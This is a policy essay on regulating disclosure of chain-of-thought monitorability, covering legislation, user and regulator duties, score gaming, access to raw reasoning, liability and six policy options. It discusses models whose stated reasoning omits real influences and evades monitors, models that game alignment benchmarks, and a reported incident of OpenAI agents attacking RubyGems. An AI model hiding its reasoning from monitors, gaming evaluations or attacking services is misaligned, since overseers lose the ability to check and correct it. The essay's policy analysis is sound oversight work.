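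The federal government has also arranged to examine powerful models before release. An executive order in June 2026 set a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A voluntary framework followed in August, but the government is keeping its rulebook private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the rulebook covers raw chains of thought or monitorability results.

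### The federal bill on reporting before release

In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal called for mandatory independent audits under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. The press release *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026) says that developers of advanced AI systems would have to give the Department of Energy "product information" before deploying them. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

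Unlike the accord, the bill would be legally binding if Congress passed it. It would also require information before a model's release, whereas SB 53 lets a developer publish its report the day the model comes out. But the press release doesn't specify whether "product information" includes detection rates, raw chains of thought or details of the architecture. Without those, the department might learn that a model was about to launch but not that it had become harder to monitor.

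Congress could also replace the state laws. Pozza and colleagues note that the Trump administration has promoted comprehensive federal legislation as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft in June called the Great American AI Act. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. If a federal law overrode the state bans on misleading safety statements without including a similar ban or a duty to report on monitorability, regulators would have less than they have now.

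## Whether disclosure should be compulsory

Current laws often allow a developer to say nothing publicly when its model becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI's candour about GPT-6 Astra was largely voluntary. A law could require disclosure to users, to regulators, or both. A duty to users would govern what developers tell people about the reasoning their products display. Under a duty to regulators, the law would set what developers must report about their tests and who may check them. These duties need separate arguments because a user such as a patient can do little with a monitor's detection rate, and a regulator learns nothing about a monitor from a notice in a chat window.

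### The case for a duty

The argument about users starts with the fact that they can't check a model's stated reasoning themselves. A patient can't run a cue test, and most leading commercial models show at most a summary of their reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that when a company hides the chain of thought, much of the risk falls on the consumers and outside developers who rely on the answers. The essay notes that when OpenAI introduced o1, those developers paid for every token of hidden reasoning and didn't receive even a summary. Barez and colleagues add that users who don't know about unfaithful reasoning may discover it only after a serious failure.

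Competition hasn't solved this, because customers can see whether a product displays its reasoning but not whether that reasoning is faithful, so competition rewards only the display. According to the same essay, DeepSeek's decision to show the full chains of its R1 model was hugely popular and put pressure on Western companies to follow. The limits of competition are a good argument for making developers tell users what they know about the displayed reasoning, but a poor one for a right to the raw chain, since even a close reading won't reveal an influence that the chain leaves out.

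The case for a duty to regulators rests on two other points. First, Davies and Bearman argue that reasoning could move out of readable text gradually, with no outside sign until monitoring fails. Second, the public can't count on learning promptly what a company's models have done. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) report that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and that independent researchers had only recently discovered this. The delay doesn't show that the agents' chains of thought had become less informative.

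In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a September 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo warn that models that don't reason in human language might perform as well as those that do, for less money. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each might stop doing so for fear that its rivals will. Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the cost to developers of keeping reasoning readable, compared with the benefit to society.

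Davies and Bearman expect disclosure to reassure companies about their rivals, but whether it would do so depends on how much a company saves by switching. The table gives invented annual profits, in billions of dollars, for one of two competing companies.

| The company's choice | Rival stays readable | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Stay readable | 10 | 2 |
| Switch, if switching saves little | 8 | 4 |
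| Switch, if switching saves a lot | 14 | 7 |

If switching saves little, the company does best by staying readable for as long as its rival does, so a verified report that the rival is still readable is all the reassurance it needs. If switching saves a lot, the company earns more by switching, whatever its rival does. Both companies then switch and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had stayed readable. Reports would show that they had switched but would not prevent it. Davies and Bearman also limit their argument to US developers, and a US disclosure requirement would offer little reassurance about a rival in another country.

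OpenAI itself now wants binding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top executive supports compulsory third-party reviews. One would expect this support both from a company willing to pay for compliance if its rivals must too, and from a large company that can afford compliance more easily than a small one. Neither description mentions stated reasoning, so such rules might still leave it out.

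### Unsettled measures and gaming

Lawmakers cannot easily require a measurement that nobody knows how to make. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report faithfulness tests alongside any claim that a chain of thought explains a model, but they concede that which tests to run and what results to demand are still open questions. Even a familiar test can give ambiguous results. If deleting a step changes the answer, the step may have mattered, or the edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, which can make the model's behaviour unpredictable. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call better tools for measuring AI safety an urgent need.

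Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, applies the same doubt to audits. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may have learned in training to game it.

A company can also inflate a score without changing the model or lying. Suppose a monitor's true detection rate is 85% for each of ten nearly identical versions of a model. A developer that tests each version on 100 harmful runs and publishes the best result will, by luck, report about 90% on average. A legal duty to disclose would make this more tempting, particularly if a low score could delay a release.

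Davies and Bearman hope to limit gaming by leaving the choice of test open and by asking for several indicators. If a developer improved its faithfulness scores while its monitor missed a growing number of harmful runs, the mismatch would be visible. But leaving the choice open also lets a company pick a test that gives flattering results.

Cotra's answer seems better. If methods are immature, companies should disclose the evidence, because nobody can develop good standards from private judgments. In the example, a reader who saw all ten results would know that 90% was lucky, and an evaluator who tested the chosen version on fresh runs would probably get something near 85%.

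The objection is therefore strong against a fixed pass mark but much weaker against a duty to publish methods and results. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to report results, methods and limitations once credible tests exist, and to stop reporting only if a test demonstrably lacks safety value. A law could include the same exception and let a regulator decide when it applies.

### Reasons for withholding raw chains

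In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, because it feared that companies would tidy the text. Korbak and colleagues had already weighed this risk against the benefit of letting users notice and report problems. They thought companies might train visible chains to look safe in order to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and they made no recommendation either way.

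Training can put pressure on chains of thought even if the company never decides to train on them. Companies often pay people to rate answers and use the ratings to train a reward model, which then scores new answers during training. If the raters can see the chain of thought, a pleasant one may raise the rating. The reward model can pass that preference on even if its input never includes a chain, and the company could still truthfully say that it never rewarded the text of the chain.

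There is some evidence that visible chains can stay candid. Anyone who runs GPT-OSS-120B can read its raw chains, yet in Young's tests those chains usually mentioned the hint that had swayed the answer. This result covers only one model and one kind of candour, so disclosure might still make chains less candid. A law that gave only evaluators access to raw chains would largely avoid this problem, because evaluators have reason to value candid chains, while a newspaper or a competitor might use them to embarrass the company.

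Competitors could also use published chains for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* lists this among OpenAI's reasons for hiding its chains, and notes that OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The essay proposes graduated access, with full chains for businesses in critical uses, enough data for safety researchers, and auditable records for regulators. Access for businesses is the hardest part to defend, because a customer may also be a competitor. A contract could forbid training on the chains, but a breach would be hard to prove.

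If a chain contains dangerous information, such as a step in making a weapon, a company can filter the copy it gives to outsiders. Filtering changes what people read but not how the company trains the model, so it doesn't create the tidying problem. But a filter could remove the passages that evaluators of dangerous capabilities need, so at least a few vetted people would have to see the unfiltered text.

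None of these objections applies to test scores. A developer can publish how many harmful runs its monitor missed without releasing a single chain.

### Trade secrets in the architecture

A network's design is harder for companies to share than its chains of thought, because a rival who learns one good idea can use it in every later model. Davies and Bearman rated companies' likelihood of agreeing to disclose architecture details at 2 out of 5. Confidential inspection would reduce the risk, and reporting only relative depth, as Redwood Research suggests, would reveal even less. The public would still have to trust whoever checked the figure.

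OpenAI also studied how several kinds of training, not just architecture, influence monitorability. A company could publish its whole design and still leave out most of what made its model harder to monitor. Regulators should therefore prioritize results, such as a fall in detection, and use confidential access to the architecture to investigate the cause.

### Warnings as a liability shield

Barez and colleagues raise an objection to their own work. If everyone knows stated reasoning can be unfaithful, developers may use that knowledge to disclaim legal or social responsibility when the reasoning misleads someone. A compulsory warning could make this easier. Suppose a medicines tool warns that its reasoning summary may omit something that changed the answer. A patient then takes the wrong dose because the answer relied on the patient's own guess, which the summary didn't mention. The company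 could reply that it had warned the patient about such omissions.

The first answer from supporters of compulsory disclosure is that warnings help users on balance, because better-informed users can better decide how much to trust a model. Experiments offer limited support for this, since people often ignore notices and can rarely tell from a general warning which answer to doubt.

Their second answer is more persuasive. Public awareness makes unfaithful reasoning a "foreseeable risk" that providers can be expected to anticipate and address. They cite the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice as examples of law and guidance that increasingly place this responsibility on providers. Providers would have to tell users about the risk and work on models with more faithful reasoning. On this view, the warning in the medicines tool is evidence against the company as well as for it, because it shows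 that the company knew of the danger. The dispute would then be about what else the company did, such as testing its summaries or telling patients to compare the dose with the leaflet.

A warning therefore shouldn't excuse a company, but a court might not agree. Barez and colleagues leave a full account of liability to later research, including whether it matters that the chain affected the answer or that the explanation misled the user. A court might well treat a clear warning as a reason to place more responsibility on the user. A law requiring the warning could settle the point by stating that the warning doesn't reduce the provider's other duties.

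The objection has little force against reports to regulators. A patient who never saw a report can't have accepted the risks it describes.

### What has changed since September 2025

Delaney and colleagues set out three ways to preserve monitorability: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy, and international agreements. The larger the monitorability tax, the stronger the mechanism would have to be. They also recommended three steps that would be worthwhile however large the tax is. Developers should publish monitorability results in system cards, governments should prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control new architectures in case readable ones disappear.

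Companies have partly taken the first step. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first for a standard release to report how much the chain of thought helps a monitor. Evaluators working inside companies now do some of the checking that Delaney and colleagues wanted governments to prepare for, though by agreement with the companies.

The release of OpenAI's Astra suggests that the voluntary norm of reporting declines in monitorability is stronger than the norm of preventing them. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper recommending that developers report such declines. OpenAI did report one, but it released Astra even though the paper also suggested that developers might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability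 fell during training. Kahn reports that Pachocki publicly said the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, but the commitment had no stated limit, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken it.

The biggest change is in the cause of the decline. Delaney and colleagues worried mainly that competition would push developers toward models that don't reason in human language. OpenAI's November study indicates that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, even if they keep reasoning in human language. If so, an agreement to keep readable architectures would solve only part of the problem. Developers might also have to give up some of a model's intelligence to keep it monitorable, which could be a much larger tax than forgoing the savings from a cheaper design.

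That would make international agreement harder to reach but also more important, since no country will want to bear such a burden alone. Pachocki has called for international coordination on AI safety, but countries can adopt domestic disclosure rules without waiting for it.

### Six options

| Option | Whom it mainly serves | What it would change | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
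| Voluntary norms | Regulators and the public | Willing companies publish more | Unflattering publicity for candid companies | Others can stay silent or select good results |
| A common measurement standard | Regulators | Results become comparable | Designing tests and replacing them as companies learn to game them | Whether anyone has to use it |
| Compulsory reporting in system cards | Regulators | Every covered developer has to test and publish | Testing; some exposure of weaknesses | Whether the figures are right and anyone acts on them |
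| Access for qualified outsiders | Regulators | Someone can check the figures against raw chains | Risk of leaks; demand for scarce evaluators | Whether the public can trust the evaluators |
| Ban on unsupported claims that a product explains itself | Users | Companies stop presenting reasoning as the real reason for an answer | Weaker marketing; disputes over wording | Companies can comply by saying nothing |
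| Limits on model design | The public | Developers can't freely adopt opaque designs | Lost efficiency and capability; possibly lost safety methods | Declines that have other causes |

Compulsory reporting interferes little with how companies work. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford defends reporting duties as requests for information that make it harder for companies "to sweep things under the rug". Davies and Bearman likewise say their indicators would be "relatively cheap" and wouldn't restrict what developers build. They may be underestimating the cost, because detecting a fall of a few percentage points takes hundreds of harmful runs.

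The duty has to include testing as well as reporting, or a company could avoid bad news by running fewer tests.

Access for qualified outsiders makes most sense alongside compulsory reporting. Independent evaluators need access to reproduce the figures a regulator receives, but access alone would leave the public dependent on whatever evaluators have time to examine and permission to publish.

A ban on unsupported claims is the easiest of the six to justify. Consumer protection law already covers some of these claims. An explicit rule could make a company produce evidence before it tells people they can "see how our AI reached its answer", so the regulator wouldn't have to prove the claim was false. The rule also works with imperfect tests, because a company couldn't justify the claim with one good cue-test score.

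Such a ban wouldn't by itself inform users. Lawmakers could also require companies to state briefly whether the displayed text is a raw chain of thought, a summary or a self-explanation. That information is easy to provide and doesn't depend on any disputed measure. The case for a general warning about faithfulness is weaker, because many people won't read it and companies may use it to deflect blame.

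Limits on design would do the most to prevent a decline but also carry the greatest risk of a serious mistake. O'Keefe and Winter argue that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. As a legal rule, that would probably have kept Astra off the market, and it could block many later models too if OpenAI is right about the trend. Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought could also rule out better safety methods. One candidate is process supervision, which trains a model on its individual reasoning steps. It might greatly improve the model's behavior but make its chain of thought somewhat less informative.

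Shah and Dragan's proposal is more flexible, since it would allow a new design if the developer showed that monitorability hadn't declined. But it raises the measurement problem again in its hardest form, because somebody would have to decide how much evidence was enough to approve a design. For now, a regulator could reasonably require notice and an outside review of a new architecture, and prohibit only long stretches of latent reasoning that nobody can monitor.

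### Which options survive the objections

| Objection | What it defeats | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Measures aren't standardised | Strict design limits with a fixed pass mark; rankings of companies | Reports that include methods; outside access; the ban on unsupported claims |
| Companies can game measures | Voluntary norms, a fixed standard or compulsory reports as the only safeguard | Reports that outsiders check on fresh cases; the ban on unsupported claims |
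| Companies would tidy public chains | A duty to publish raw chains | All six options, if raw chains stay with evaluators |
| Rivals could train on chains | A duty to publish raw chains; open access for business customers | All six options, if contracts and security restrict access |
| Chains may contain dangerous content | Unfiltered publication | All six options, with vetted evaluators for the most sensitive text |
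| Architecture is a trade secret | Publication of designs; design limits that nobody may inspect | Reports of test results; confidential inspection; the ban on unsupported claims |
| A warning may disclaim responsibility | A notice that counts as full compliance | All six options; also a notice that leaves other duties intact |

Companies have better reasons to raise the three objections about raw chains than any of the others. These objections count against publishing everything, a seventh option that even advocates of disclosure mostly don't want, but they don't rule out any of the other six.

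A duty also has to fall on someone who can carry it out. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model can label the reasoning text correctly and avoid claiming that it explains a decision. But the bank usually can't compare a summary with the raw chain of thought, so the developer should have to run that test and give the bank the results. The bank would still need to test the assistant on its own loan decisions, since the developer's results on general questions may be a poor guide to them.
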